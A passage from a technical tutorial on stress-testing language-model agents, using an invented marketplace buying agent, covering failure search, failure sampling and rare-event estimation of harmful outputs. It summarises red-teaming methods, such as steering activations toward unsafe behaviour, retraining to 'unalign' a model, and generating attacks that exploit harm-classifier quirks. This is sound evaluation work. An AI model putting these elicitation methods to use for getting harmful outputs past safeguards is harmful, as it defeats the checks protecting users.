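Many of the other modes were degenerate too. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's were often a fragment of it. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with one right answer. When many answers are possible, each gets little probability, so the empty reply is the most likely. A Chinese–English translation model had empty modes more often for longer inputs. The probability of an empty output fell as inputs got longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any single good translation.

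Newer models still produce repetitive text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found it in 6.8% of texts that models generated without a chat format. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models, and the repeated phrases averaged 186 characters. Repetition is a particular danger for a search that rewards a high average log-probability, because each further copy of a phrase is easy to predict and can raise the average.

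In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) offer a rival explanation based on translation models. They argue that the fault lies in searching for the mode at all, because the models spread their probability so thinly that the mode is nearly arbitrary. For sentences like those in training, 1,000 sampled translations of each sentence covered only 16% to 58% of the probability on average. For sentences from a different source, in languages with little training data, they covered less than 1%, and for more than half of those sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

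The samples resembled human translations in length and word frequency more closely than the output of beam search did. Beam search approximates the mode by keeping a few of the most probable partial translations at each step. When an empty translation appeared among the 1,000 samples, it usually appeared only once. Eikema and Aziz conclude that decisions should use the whole distribution, for instance by choosing the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the other samples.

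*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if the most probable token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, a random text of 20 tokens consists entirely of such tokens about once in 9 million draws. Ordinary text lies in the typical set, the information-theory term for texts whose average log-probability per token is close to its expected value. A search for maximum probability moves away from this set.

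The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about what remains once the bad texts are removed. If only a few bad texts outrank the good ones, the most probable remaining text should be sensible. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by fixing the length of the output. For one Chinese headline about a bombing, the translation model's mode was the empty text, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable text of exactly 12 tokens, at −9.60, was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." Nearly all the fixed-length modes were fluent and relevant when the length was enough for a sentence.

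This favours Yoshida and colleagues' explanation of why modes are bad, although their exact search reached only 12 tokens. Eikema and Aziz's point still holds, because a fluent mode is only one of very many texts with similar probabilities. In *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021) add that bad training examples may not be the only cause of bad modes. They built artificial languages with about 12 million possible texts, few enough to compare every probability. The most probable texts of the true distribution could drop in rank when data were collected, when a model learned from them, and when an algorithm searched the model.

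### Restricting the search

Yoshida and colleagues call their remedy attribute-conditional search. It looks for the text y that maximises P(y | A(y) = a), where A(y) is some attribute of the text, such as its length. Dividing the score by length is not a substitute, because a copy of the prompt can be as long as a proper answer.

One method for longer texts is beam search with a small classifier. At each step, the classifier estimates the probability that each partial text will have a chosen attribute once finished, and the search adds the logarithm of that estimate to the partial text's log-probability. With LLaMA-7B, the attribute was a high rating from a reward model. People preferred the resulting answers in 55% of comparisons and those from ordinary beam search in 31%.

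A stress test needs a narrower attribute than "rated highly", because a reward model's preferences could distort the choice of scenarios just as reward training distorts probabilities. Rules that a program can check are safer, for example that an entry has 20 to 40 tokens, reports exactly one event and repeats no phrase. In a given state, such a rule adds the same constant, −log P(A = a | s), to the log-probability of every text it allows, so their order stays the same. The tester can also require each text's average log-probability to fall within the range of real log entries, which excludes both repetitive loops and gibberish.

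Structured fields avoid most of the problem. Eikema and Aziz note that choosing the most probable option makes sense when there are few options and the probability is concentrated.

### Setting the failure bonus

Blank and very short texts are also a danger when the bonus for failure, R_E, is too small. Let C be the cost of a run, meaning its negative log-probability, and d the miss distance of a harmless run. The failing run scores higher only if

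$$R_E+d>C_{\text{fail}}-C_{\text{harmless}}.$$

At 2.5 nats per token, 200 tokens of messages reduce the log-probability by 500 nats, while a blank message may barely reduce it. In this invented example, the miss distance is the number of dollars the customer has left.

| Run | Cost | Miss distance | Total with bonus 300 | Total with bonus 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, agent overspends | 500 | none | −200 | 100 |
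| 200 tokens, no failure | 500 | 5 | −505 | −505 |
| Blank message, no failure | 8 | 20 | −28 | −28 |

With a bonus of 300, the search learns to send blank messages. The bonus must exceed 472 for the failing run to win.

The tester doesn't know in advance how unlikely the failure will be, so the bonus should exceed the negative log probability of the least likely run worth finding. Koren and colleagues instead give a reward of 0 for a failure and a penalty for a run without one, but only the gap between the two matters. Their examples use penalties of 10,000 for the cart and pole, 100,000 for the pedestrian crossing and infinity for the aircraft. A penalty of 10,000 would be too small for 40 rounds of 200 tokens each, which have a total negative log probability of about 20,000 nats. An infinite penalty ranks every failure above every harmless run, but it makes the miss distance useless because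 all harmless runs score the same.

A very large bonus causes a different problem when the search trains a generator, because reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. With a bonus of 10,000, raising the generator's failure rate from 98% to 99% adds 100 nats to the average reward, so training will favour slightly more reliable failures even if the messages become much less likely. The tester can limit the damage by storing every failing run and ranking them afterwards by log-probability alone. Lee and colleagues similarly keep the best run from the whole search, since it often comes from a random continuation that the tree doesn't record.

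Even a correct bonus doesn't guarantee that the search will find a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a reward for likely actions can teach an algorithm to take only those actions, so it may never reach a failure and earn the bonus. A miss distance normally guides the search toward failures. Where nobody can define one, they use Go-Explore, which returns to promising states it has already reached and explores from there. It found collisions at a simulated pedestrian crossing in cases that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

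Among failures, the total log-probability still favours short messages, whatever the bonus. Structured records remove this bias and make the bonus easy to set. If the other fields have the same probabilities for every event, the rarest combination in the marketplace record has a probability of 1 in a million, which is a negative log-probability of 13.8 nats. The total for a run of 20 rounds is then at most 276 nats, so a bonus of 300 is always enough.

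### Searching a list of perturbations

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues test language models that make decisions for a simulated car, a lunar lander and a robot among pedestrians, without using generated disturbances. In the driving test, they freeze the simulation at one moment and change the prompt that describes the traffic. The search can make nine changes to the prompt: ask for a cautious or an aggressive driving style, remove any of four sensor readings, remove worked examples, add sensor noise, or shuffle the order of the details.

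At least one sensor must remain, so there are 15 possible sensor combinations. The driving style, examples, noise and order have two settings each, which gives 15 × 16 = 240 prompts. The model answers each prompt five times, and the software stores the answers so that the same changes always give the same result. Tree search then looks for the changes that most increase an "undesirability" score U, which measures either how much the five answers disagree or how badly they turn out in the simulation.

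The reward at each step is the increase in U. Over a sequence of changes, these increases add up to the final value of U, so the total doesn't depend on how likely the changes are. Losing the position sensor is rewarded the same as losing the lane detector, even if one fails far more often. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest penalising the removal of sensors that seldom fail. With invented failure rates of 1 in 1,000 for the position sensor and 1 in 50 for the lane detector, the log-probabilities would be −6.9 and −3.9 nats. Maintenance records could supply such rates without a language model. The driving style needs no probability because the designer chooses it, which makes it part of the system under test.

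Small searches gave similar results to nearly complete ones. In trees that covered about 60 of the 240 prompts, 41% to 47% of the visited prompts produced three or more different actions among the five answers, compared with 45% to 46% in the largest trees. A small search is therefore useful for describing a planner. However, a search that concentrated strongly on bad prompts should have found a higher share of them, so by this measure the guidance added little.

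A short list also allows an exact search for the most likely failure. The tester ranks all partial runs by probability and always extends the most probable one. Since extending a run can never raise its probability, the first failing run to reach the top of the ranking is the most likely failure. The marketplace record has three named disturbances, each with 27 combinations of the other fields. Over 20 rounds, this gives 1,620 runs with one disturbance and about 1.2 million with two. A tester can simulate all the single-disturbance runs, but language-model agents may make it impractical to simulate all the runs with two.

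### One failure or a sample of failures

The most likely failure is a concrete run that a developer can replay and repair. But several unrelated faults may be almost as likely, and a search that converges on one of them leaves the others unreported. The alternative is to sample failing runs in proportion to their probability. If τ is a run, p(τ) its probability and E the set of failures, the samples should follow

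$$f(\tau)=\begin{cases}p(\tau)/P(E) & \text{if } \tau \text{ fails}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) adds that this distribution is the best one for estimating the total probability of failure.

Suppose that in the marketplace, a late reply, a payment failure and a revised paid order each always make the agent overspend. The table shows how often each would appear among sampled failures with correct probabilities and with the faulty models from the first section.

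| Disturbance | True probability | Correct sample | Model A: probabilities ten times too small | Model B: log-probabilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best seller replies late | 0.05 | 82% | 82% | 96% |
| Payment service fails | 0.01 | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Customer revises a paid order | 0.001 | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |

All three models give the same most likely failure. A sample of failures provides more information than the single most likely one, but it requires correct ratios between the probabilities, so Model B distorts it. Model A's probabilities are off by a constant factor, which cancels when p(τ) is divided by P(E), so the sample is unaffected.

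Sampling shows how often each kind of event occurs, while a search for the mode compares individual texts. Suppose late replies have 10,000 equally likely wordings, each with a probability of 0.000005, and the payment notice has one wording, with a probability of 0.01. A search for the most probable failing text returns the payment notice, but 82% of sampled failures are still late replies. The drawback of sampling is that samples contain incidental oddities, which Yoshida and colleagues illustrate with 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of a spelling error. The most probable story has no errors, but a typical sample has ten. Sampled complaints will likewise contain odd details unrelated to the failure, so the tester should group them by event before drawing conclusions from any one of them.

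When failures are common, the tester can run the simulation with random disturbances and keep the runs that fail. At a failure rate of 6.1% per round, 100 failures take about 1,600 rounds. For rarer failures, a Markov chain can start from one failing run and repeatedly propose a small change. If the changed run doesn't fail, the chain stays where it is. If it does, the chain moves to it with probability p(new)/p(old), or with certainty when the new run is more likely. This rule is correct when each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse. The method needs only ratios of probabilities, but the chain can spend a long time among payment failures before it reaches a late reply.

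Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, run several chains to cover different types of failure. In tests on a pendulum, a car and a lunar lander, their method needed fewer simulations and covered more of the possible disturbances than black-box methods. However, the chains use gradients through the simulator, which a marketplace of agents exchanging written messages doesn't provide. The method in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) doesn't need gradients. It trains a generative model to produce disturbances that lead to failure, because chains without gradients work poorly when a run contains many variables.

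In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues extend many partial texts in parallel and spend more computation on those that a learned function estimates to be promising. They used this method to sample undesirable outputs from a base model, and they derived bounds on how far the samples are from the intended distribution. A tester needs such a check because parallel sampling can end with many copies of a few texts, as Talwar and colleagues found with cooled distributions. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains a generator to sample in proportion to a reward that combines harm with likelihood, and reports that too little weight on likelihood leads to improbable texts that merely exploit quirks of the harm classifier.

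A proportional sample can still miss the failure that costs most. In the example, revised orders make up 1.6% of the failures, so a sample of 100 failures has a 19% chance of containing none. But each one costs 2,000 dollars, so they may account for most of the money lost. A tester who cares about severity should therefore also search for each type of disturbance separately and report the most likely failing run for each.

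## Estimating the total probability of failure

A sample of failures shows how they divide among causes, but not how often the system fails. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing runs, and the most likely failure may be a negligible part of it. Suppose one failure follows from a single text with a log-probability of −30 nats, and another follows from any of 10¹² texts at −40 nats each. The single text has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. Each of the others is 22,000 times less likely, but together they have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, 45 million times that of the single text.

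Written disturbances normally have this many variants. A message with 40 places where either of two words would fit has 2⁴⁰ versions, or about 1.1 × 10¹². A best search result of −30 nats therefore doesn't give the tester an upper bound on the total probability of failure.

The simplest estimate of the total, μ, is the share of randomly simulated runs that fail. A relative standard error of 10% again takes about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs if one run in a million fails. Much smaller samples usually contain no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically return none, which does not mean that the failure rate is zero. At 95% confidence, 2,000 runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.15%.

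### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, the proposal q, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let Φ(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) gives

$$\mu=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\Phi(\tau)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,\Phi(\tau).$$

The last sum is an average over runs from q. The tester can therefore draw n runs from q and compute

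$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,\Phi(\tau_i),\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

This estimate is correct on average if q gives a positive probability to every failing run that is possible under p. A generator that truncates its distribution, as ASTPrompter's did, can break this condition.

Suppose a marketplace agent now handles late replies and payment failures but still overspends whenever a customer revises a paid order (1 round in 1,000) or forwards forged bank instructions (1 round in 10,000, a figure made up for this example). Its true failure rate is then 0.0011. The table compares two proposals.

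| Disturbance | True probability | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised paid order | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Forged bank instructions | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Anything else (no failure) | 0.9989 | 0.5 | | 0.4999 | |

In 1,000 rounds, the balanced proposal produces about 400 revised orders and 100 forgeries. The weights of the revised orders add up to 1.0 and those of the forgeries to 0.1. Dividing the total of 1.1 by 1,000 gives an estimated failure probability of 0.0011, with a relative standard error of 3.4%. Plain sampling would need about 790,000 rounds for the same precision.

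The lopsided proposal produces just as many failures, but in 90% of samples of 1,000 rounds they are all forgeries. The estimate is then about 0.0001, 11 times too low. In most of the remaining samples, a single revised order appears, and its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 0.01, nine times too high. The average over many samples is correct, but hardly any single sample comes close. When a sample contains only forgeries, the effective sample size does not reveal this error, because the forgeries all have the same weight and the missing failure is not part of the calculation.

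Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the estimator's variance into two parts that explain the difference:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail. The chi-square divergence χ² measures how far the proposal's mix of failures is from the true mix, and it is zero when they match. Both proposals have an r of about 0.5, so the first term is about 1. The second term is 0.15 for the balanced proposal and about 8,260 for the lopsided one, so the lopsided proposal is nine times less efficient than plain sampling. The ideal proposal is the distribution of real failures from the previous section, because every weight then equals μ and the variance is zero, but computing it requires μ, the probability the tester is trying to estimate.

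The weight of a text is the product of one ratio per token. A proposal that differs moderately from p at each token can therefore give a few texts enormous weights, and a finite sample will usually miss those texts.

### Estimators for rare model outputs

Several papers from 2026 adapt these ideas to language models. Most fix the prompt and estimate how often random variation in the model's output produces a rare event. Others make the output deterministic and vary the input, which is closer to searching over disturbances.

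Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build a proposal by computing a direction in the model's internal activations that separates safe from unsafe behaviour, then adding it to the activations as the model generates text. To keep the weights moderate, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original ones, or switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. They choose the steering strength, mixing share and switching point together, using a tenth of the prompts.

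Yang and colleagues retrain the model instead. Their method, iterative unalignment, adjusts a small set of added parameters to increase a surrogate. The surrogate is a quantity that rises as the event becomes more likely, and the model can compute it even for runs that don't fail. For the event "this word appears", it is the word's average log-probability. A penalty limits how far the proposal moves from the original model, and the training software tightens the penalty when the effective sample size falls. The surrogate may include harmless runs, since Φ later sets their contribution to zero, but it must cover all the important ways to fail, because the penalty can't recover a failure that the surrogate misses.

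Weighted ensemble sampling needs no proposal distribution. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model to generate many texts in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished texts by how likely each seems to end in the event, then copy texts in some groups and drop texts in others. Suppose two of 100 texts seem likely to end in the event, and every text has a weight of 0.01. The two can be replaced with 50 copies weighted 0.0004 each, and the other 98 reduced to 50 texts weighted 0.0196 each. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor, although a poor grouping wastes computation.

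*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses path sampling, a method from statistical physics. At each step, a Markov chain cuts the current text at a random point and the model writes a new ending. The chain keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how its score, such as reading difficulty, compares with the old version's. Chains with stronger or weaker preferences for certain scores sample different parts of the distribution, and reweighting combines their samples into a single distribution. In the basic version, the model's probabilities cancel in the rule for accepting a change, so the method works with interfaces that return only text.

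For varying inputs, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use multilevel splitting to estimate the probability that a chosen token becomes the model's top prediction for a random input. The method expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones, so one in a million could become six steps of one in ten. At each step, the algorithm keeps the cases that score above a threshold, copies them, changes the copies slightly, and measures what share reaches the next threshold. Because text can't be changed in small steps, they change the model's internal activations instead and fit a statistical distribution to represent realistic ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a similar product of probabilities, under a reference distribution that the tester has to choose.

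| Method | What varies | Models | Rarest probability with a reference value | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposals | Output | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 3 7B, Phi-4 | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Iterative unalignment | Output | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2.6B | About 10⁻⁹ | Median of 5,670 times less compute for single words rarer than 10⁻⁷, including training |
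| Weighted ensemble | Output | TinyStories-33M, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 times fewer samples at that probability, with the best grouping |
| Path sampling | Output | TinyStories-8M | The range that 4.2 million plain samples cover | No single factor; reaches densities orders of magnitude lower for the same number of tokens |
| Multilevel splitting | Input | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | About 10⁻⁹ | No single factor; the reference values took 4.3 billion plain samples |

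Savings over plain sampling are largest for the simplest events. For single words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in a 50-token text, Yang and colleagues needed about 1,100 samples after training to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95% of repetitions, while plain sampling needed 92 million. They chose these events because a model's next-token probabilities allow an accurate reference value even when the word never appears. For combinations of three words, the saving, including training, was at most a factor of 35 when the order mattered and 11 when it didn't. For combinations more common than about 1 in 12,000, the method was less efficient than plain sampling once training was included. An agent that pays twice for one order resembles a combination more than a single word, so a tester shouldn't expect to reduce sampling by a factor of thousands.

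Angell and colleagues study more realistic events, harmful answers to 313 requests, but have less data to check their estimates against. Their reference values come from 10,000 plain samples per request, too few to confirm a probability much below 10⁻⁴. The paper also lists estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which could be far too low if the steered model missed a common way of giving a harmful answer.

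How the methods compare also depends on the event. Yang and colleagues ran path sampling on their word events with 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method. Path sampling was accurate for moderately rare words but produced no hits for words with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. On Liu and colleagues' toxic-story prompt, the average estimate from steering was 35% too high, while the averages from their own method's best settings were within about 4%. But with one of those settings, the standard deviation of the estimates across 40 repetitions was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself (1.3 × 10⁻⁵), so a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

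Standard error measures can hide such problems. Under relative squared error, an estimator that always returns zero scores 1, which is better than the score of one that always returns 2.1 times the true probability. Yang and colleagues instead measure error in orders of magnitude and report the bound that 95% of repetitions stay within. Parulekar and Liu use a scoring rule that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

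The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When both counted about equally, multilevel splitting scored better than the older methods on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate scored best. A tester deciding whether to release a payment agent would probably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, so the tester should set the penalty before choosing an estimator.

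### When the model's probabilities are exact

In all four methods that vary the output, p is the tested model's own distribution. If the tester uses the deployed settings, the probabilities in the weights are exact, and more samples bring the estimate closer to the real failure rate for that prompt. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling and from the judge that decides which outputs count as failures.

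In the marketplace, this covers randomness in the buying agent's own choices under fixed disturbances and in messages from a seller's agent whose model and instructions the tester knows. It also extends to models that reason before they answer. Angell and colleagues show that the weight must then include the probabilities of both the reasoning and the answer, which requires access to both.

However, an exact result for one prompt is a poor guide to the result for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. A buying agent may be just as sensitive to how a customer phrases a complaint, so its overall failure rate depends on how often customers use each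 phrasing.

They also predicted the worst case among new requests. If a share F of requests has a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests reaches or exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted this chance well for the other 70%. But both groups came from a random split of the same requests, so this result doesn't show how well estimates from a tester's generated customers would predict failures with a marketplace's real ones.

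### When the model stands in for people or events

When a language model supplies the probabilities of customers' messages or outages, the estimate converges to the failure rate under those probabilities, which may differ from the real rate. Drawing more samples does not correct the difference. A tester could easily overlook this in Angell and colleagues' proposed extension to conversations, where a simulator writes the user's turns. The simulator's probabilities cancel, so the weights depend only on the probabilities of the tested model's replies and can be stable even if the simulated users behave unlike real ones.

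Other methods have the same dependence. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the activations, rather than to insufficient sampling. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a fleet of language models violates its safety policy per turn of conversation, given an assumed share of adversarial users. If nearly all violations come from those users, doubling the assumed share doubles the estimate.

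A model can also assign high probabilities to messages that no person would write. In McAllister Dorman and colleagues' experiment, one of the hardest stories to read repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, and the model gave such texts high probabilities. If messages like this confuse a buying agent, they inflate the estimated failure rate.

Small errors in token probabilities accumulate, as the effects of truncation did. An error of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens, which multiplies the weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In a sample of 1,000 failures with otherwise equal weights, one failing text with this error accounts for 96% of the estimate.

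This calculation assumes that the errors all have the same sign. Independent errors of the same size that average zero would add up to only about 0.7 nats, or a factor of two in the probability. But reporting bias, post-training and drift in long texts can each shift many tokens in the same direction, so a tester can't rely on the errors cancelling.

The total variation distance limits how wrong the final estimate can be. No event's probability can differ by more than this distance, and failure is an event, so

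$$|\mu_{\text{model}}-\mu_{\text{real}}|\le \mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{model}},p_{\text{real}}).$$

For a failure rate of one in a million, this bound is informative only if the distance is also around one in a million. If the distance is 0.01 and the estimated rate is one in a million, the real rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Even after reweighting, the Korean personas described earlier were 0.0073 from the population register on just three attributes, which is 7,300 times too far. A tester would also struggle to confirm that the distance is small enough, because no test can reliably detect a difference of one in a million with far fewer than a million real records.

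The bound describes the worst case, and two distributions can differ greatly in ways that never affect failure, such as spelling. If the agent's behaviour depends only on a structured record of the disturbance, then only the distribution of records matters. The distance between two distributions of records is never larger than the distance between the distributions of full texts, but it will still be too large for very rare failures. For example, if the rate of payment failures comes from 10,000 recorded rounds, the standard error of that rate alone is about 0.001.

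A bound on ratios is more useful for rare events. If the model's probability for every failing run is within a factor c of the real one, its total probability of failure is also within a factor c. To get within a factor of ten, the errors in log probability over a run must add up to less than 2.3 nats. That allows an average error of 0.012 nats per token in a 200-token text, which is probably unattainable, but 0.58 nats per field in a four-field record. The tester still has to show that the model's probabilities for the fields are this accurate for the rare options that cause failures.

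### Comparing two systems

Often a tester needs to know only whether a new version of the agent fails less often than the old one. If both versions face the same disturbance model, some of its errors can cancel. Let c(x) be the model's probability for disturbance x divided by the real one, and let c̄ be the average of c(x) over a version's real failures. Then

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{model}}^{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{model}}^{\text{old}}}=\frac{\mu_{\text{real}}^{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{real}}^{\text{old}}}\cdot\frac{\bar c_{\text{new}}}{\bar c_{\text{old}}}.$$

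The estimated ratio is correct if the model's probabilities for both versions' failures are off by the same average factor. The hypothetical error in the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS was this kind of error.

If the versions fail for different reasons, the condition may not hold. Suppose the old version overspends only after late replies, which occur in 5% of rounds, and the new one only after payment failures, which occur in 1%. A language model trained on much more text about payment failures than late replies might assign these events probabilities of 0.5% for late replies and 2% for payment failures. The new version would then seem to fail four times as often as the old one, although it actually fails a fifth as often.

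Running both versions on the same scenarios shows how much of the comparison depends on such errors. Scenarios in which both versions fail cancel in the difference, which leaves

$$\mu^{\text{old}}-\mu^{\text{new}}=P(\text{only the old version fails})-P(\text{only the new version fails}).$$

If the new version never fails where the old one succeeds, it is at least as safe under any disturbance model, although the size of the improvement remains uncertain. If each version has failures that the other avoids, which one is safer depends on the probability that only the old version fails and the probability that only the new one does. The comparison stays correct when each estimate is wrong by up to a factor of c in either direction, as long as one estimate is more than c² times the other. For example, if the estimated probability is 0.004 that only the old version fails and 0.0002 that only the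 new one does, the ratio is 20, so the new version is safer unless the errors exceed a factor of about 4.5.

If the scenarios used to compare the two versions come from a search for the old version's failures, they will rarely include one in which only the new version fails, so the new version will look better than it is. The tester should search for each version's failures and include both sets of scenarios.

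The same applies to importance sampling. Liu and colleagues found that proposals built for one definition of failure underestimated the probability of a broader one by about 60%, while most of their weighted ensemble estimates, which reused the original model's texts, stayed within a few per cent. A proposal built for the old version's failures can likewise miss the new version's. Drawing half of the runs from each version's proposal and dividing p by the average of the two proposals' probabilities prevents this. Each weight is then at most twice what the better-suited proposal would have given.

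Agents also influence the disturbances that follow. If the new version asks customers more questions, the language model writes more customer messages, and errors accumulate over more tokens. The two versions then face different sequences of disturbances, even though the disturbance model is the same. Outages and other events that don't depend on the agent's behaviour avoid this problem, so comparisons based on them are more reliable than those based on long conversations.

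An operator who knows the old version's real failure rate can also use a reliable ratio to estimate the new version's real rate. For example, if the old version overspent on 3 in 10,000 real purchases and the new one fails a fifth as often in the comparison, the new version's expected rate is 0.6 in 10,000.

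## Testing the measure and choosing an alternative

Errors in the disturbance model affect every ranking of failures and every risk estimate based on it. If a marketplace records what happens in each round, a tester can measure many of these errors before running a search. The thresholds in this table are matters of judgement, and they assume that the tester accepts an error of about a factor of two, or 0.7 nats, in the ratio between two event probabilities.

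| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Regress the log of recorded event rates on the model's log-probabilities | For ranking: the same order. For ratios: a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, with every event within 0.35 nats of the line. For absolute values: every log-probability also within 0.7 nats of the log rate |
| Compare the log loss on later records with that of a frequency table | A lower loss than the table's, by at least two standard errors |
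| Reword each event | A standard deviation across wordings below 0.5 nats |
| Add a detail to each event | No increase in the event's probability |
| Rescore with a second model and another temperature | Each scorer's ten most likely failures stay in the other's top twenty |

### Comparing scores with recorded rates

The regression fits the line

$$\log f_e=a+b\,\log P(e),$$

where f_e is the share of recorded rounds in which event e occurred and P(e) is the model's probability for it. If the points lie close to a line with a slope b of 1, the model's ratios are right. If a is also 0, so are its absolute values. The faulty Model A, whose failure probabilities were ten times too small, has a slope of 1 and an a of 2.3. Model B, which doubled every log-probability, has a slope of 0.5. A positive slope other than 1 supports at most the order of the events.

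In this invented example, a marketplace has records of 100,000 rounds and two candidate scorers, Models C and D.

| Event | Rounds | Log of recorded rate | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best seller replies late | 5,000 | −3.0 | −6.2 | −5.0 |
| Payment service fails | 1,000 | −4.6 | −9.0 | −4.0 |
| Seller changes the price of an offer | 300 | −5.8 | −11.8 | −6.0 |
| Delivery service rejects the address | 150 | −6.5 | −12.8 | −7.0 |
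| Customer revises a paid order | 100 | −6.9 | −14.0 | −7.5 |
| Customer forwards forged bank instructions | 10 | −9.2 | −18.2 | −6.5 |

With x for a model's log-probabilities, y for the log rates and bars for their averages, the slope is

$$b=\frac{\sum (x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sum (x-\bar x)^2}.$$

The log rates average −6.0 and Model C's scores average −12.0. The sums come to about 44 and 86, so the slope is 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.54. Model C ranks the events correctly, but it makes a late reply 2,400 times as likely as a revised order, while the ratio in the records is 50. Multiplying its log-probabilities by 0.51, equivalent to a temperature of about 2, brings the ratio to 54. The slope after this correction is 1 by construction, so the tester has to check the correction on events or months not used in the fit.

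For Model D the sums are 9.3 and 8.5, which gives a slope of 1.09. The slope alone is not enough to accept the model, because its confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 2.8. Forged instructions lie 2.7 nats below the line and late replies 1.9 nats above it, as expected from a model with strong reporting bias. Model D makes a late reply only 4.5 times as likely as a forgery, while the ratio in the records is 500. It also gets the order of the disturbances wrong, despite the positive slope.

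The recorded rates have sampling error. A count of ten has a standard error of about 0.32 nats in its logarithm, so the forgeries alone aren't enough to determine whether a model is within 0.35 nats of the truth. The logarithm of a zero count is undefined, and leaving out events that never occurred biases the fit, because they are the rare ones. A Poisson regression can include the zeros because it predicts counts instead of their logarithms. The tester should also enter some events twice to check that the probabilities respond to the state, for instance payment failures in calm rounds and payment failures after an entry about slow card payments.

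### Beating a frequency table

A frequency table sets each event's probability to its share of the earlier records and ignores the current state. A language model is worth using for events only if it predicts later records better than this table does, and the difference can be hard to detect. Suppose payment failures occur in 4% of the rounds that follow an entry about slow payments, and such rounds make up a tenth of the total. If the overall failure rate is 1%, the rate in the other rounds is about 0.67%. A model that predicted these rates exactly would lower the log loss by only 0.0032 nats per round. The tester would need about 3,500 rounds for the expected gain to be twice its standard error.

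With enough data, a table of probabilities estimated from counts is a strong alternative to a language model. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) drew artificial records from 80 published Bayesian networks, which are models that link events through tables of conditional probabilities. They then tried to recover each network's tables. Combining the records with a language model's estimates worked best for small samples. It still helped with 1,000 records, mainly because some combinations of conditions had hardly occurred. With 10,000 records, the counts alone were best.

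### Rewording events and adding detail

*Surface Form Competition* showed that different wordings of one idea can score differently. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures how much word choice matters, using grammatical sentences with common or rare vocabulary. In every base model tested, the log-probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer, by an average of 2.58 from the most common group to the rarest. Over a ten-word description, this difference would add up to several times the 3.9 nats that separate a late reply from a revised order.

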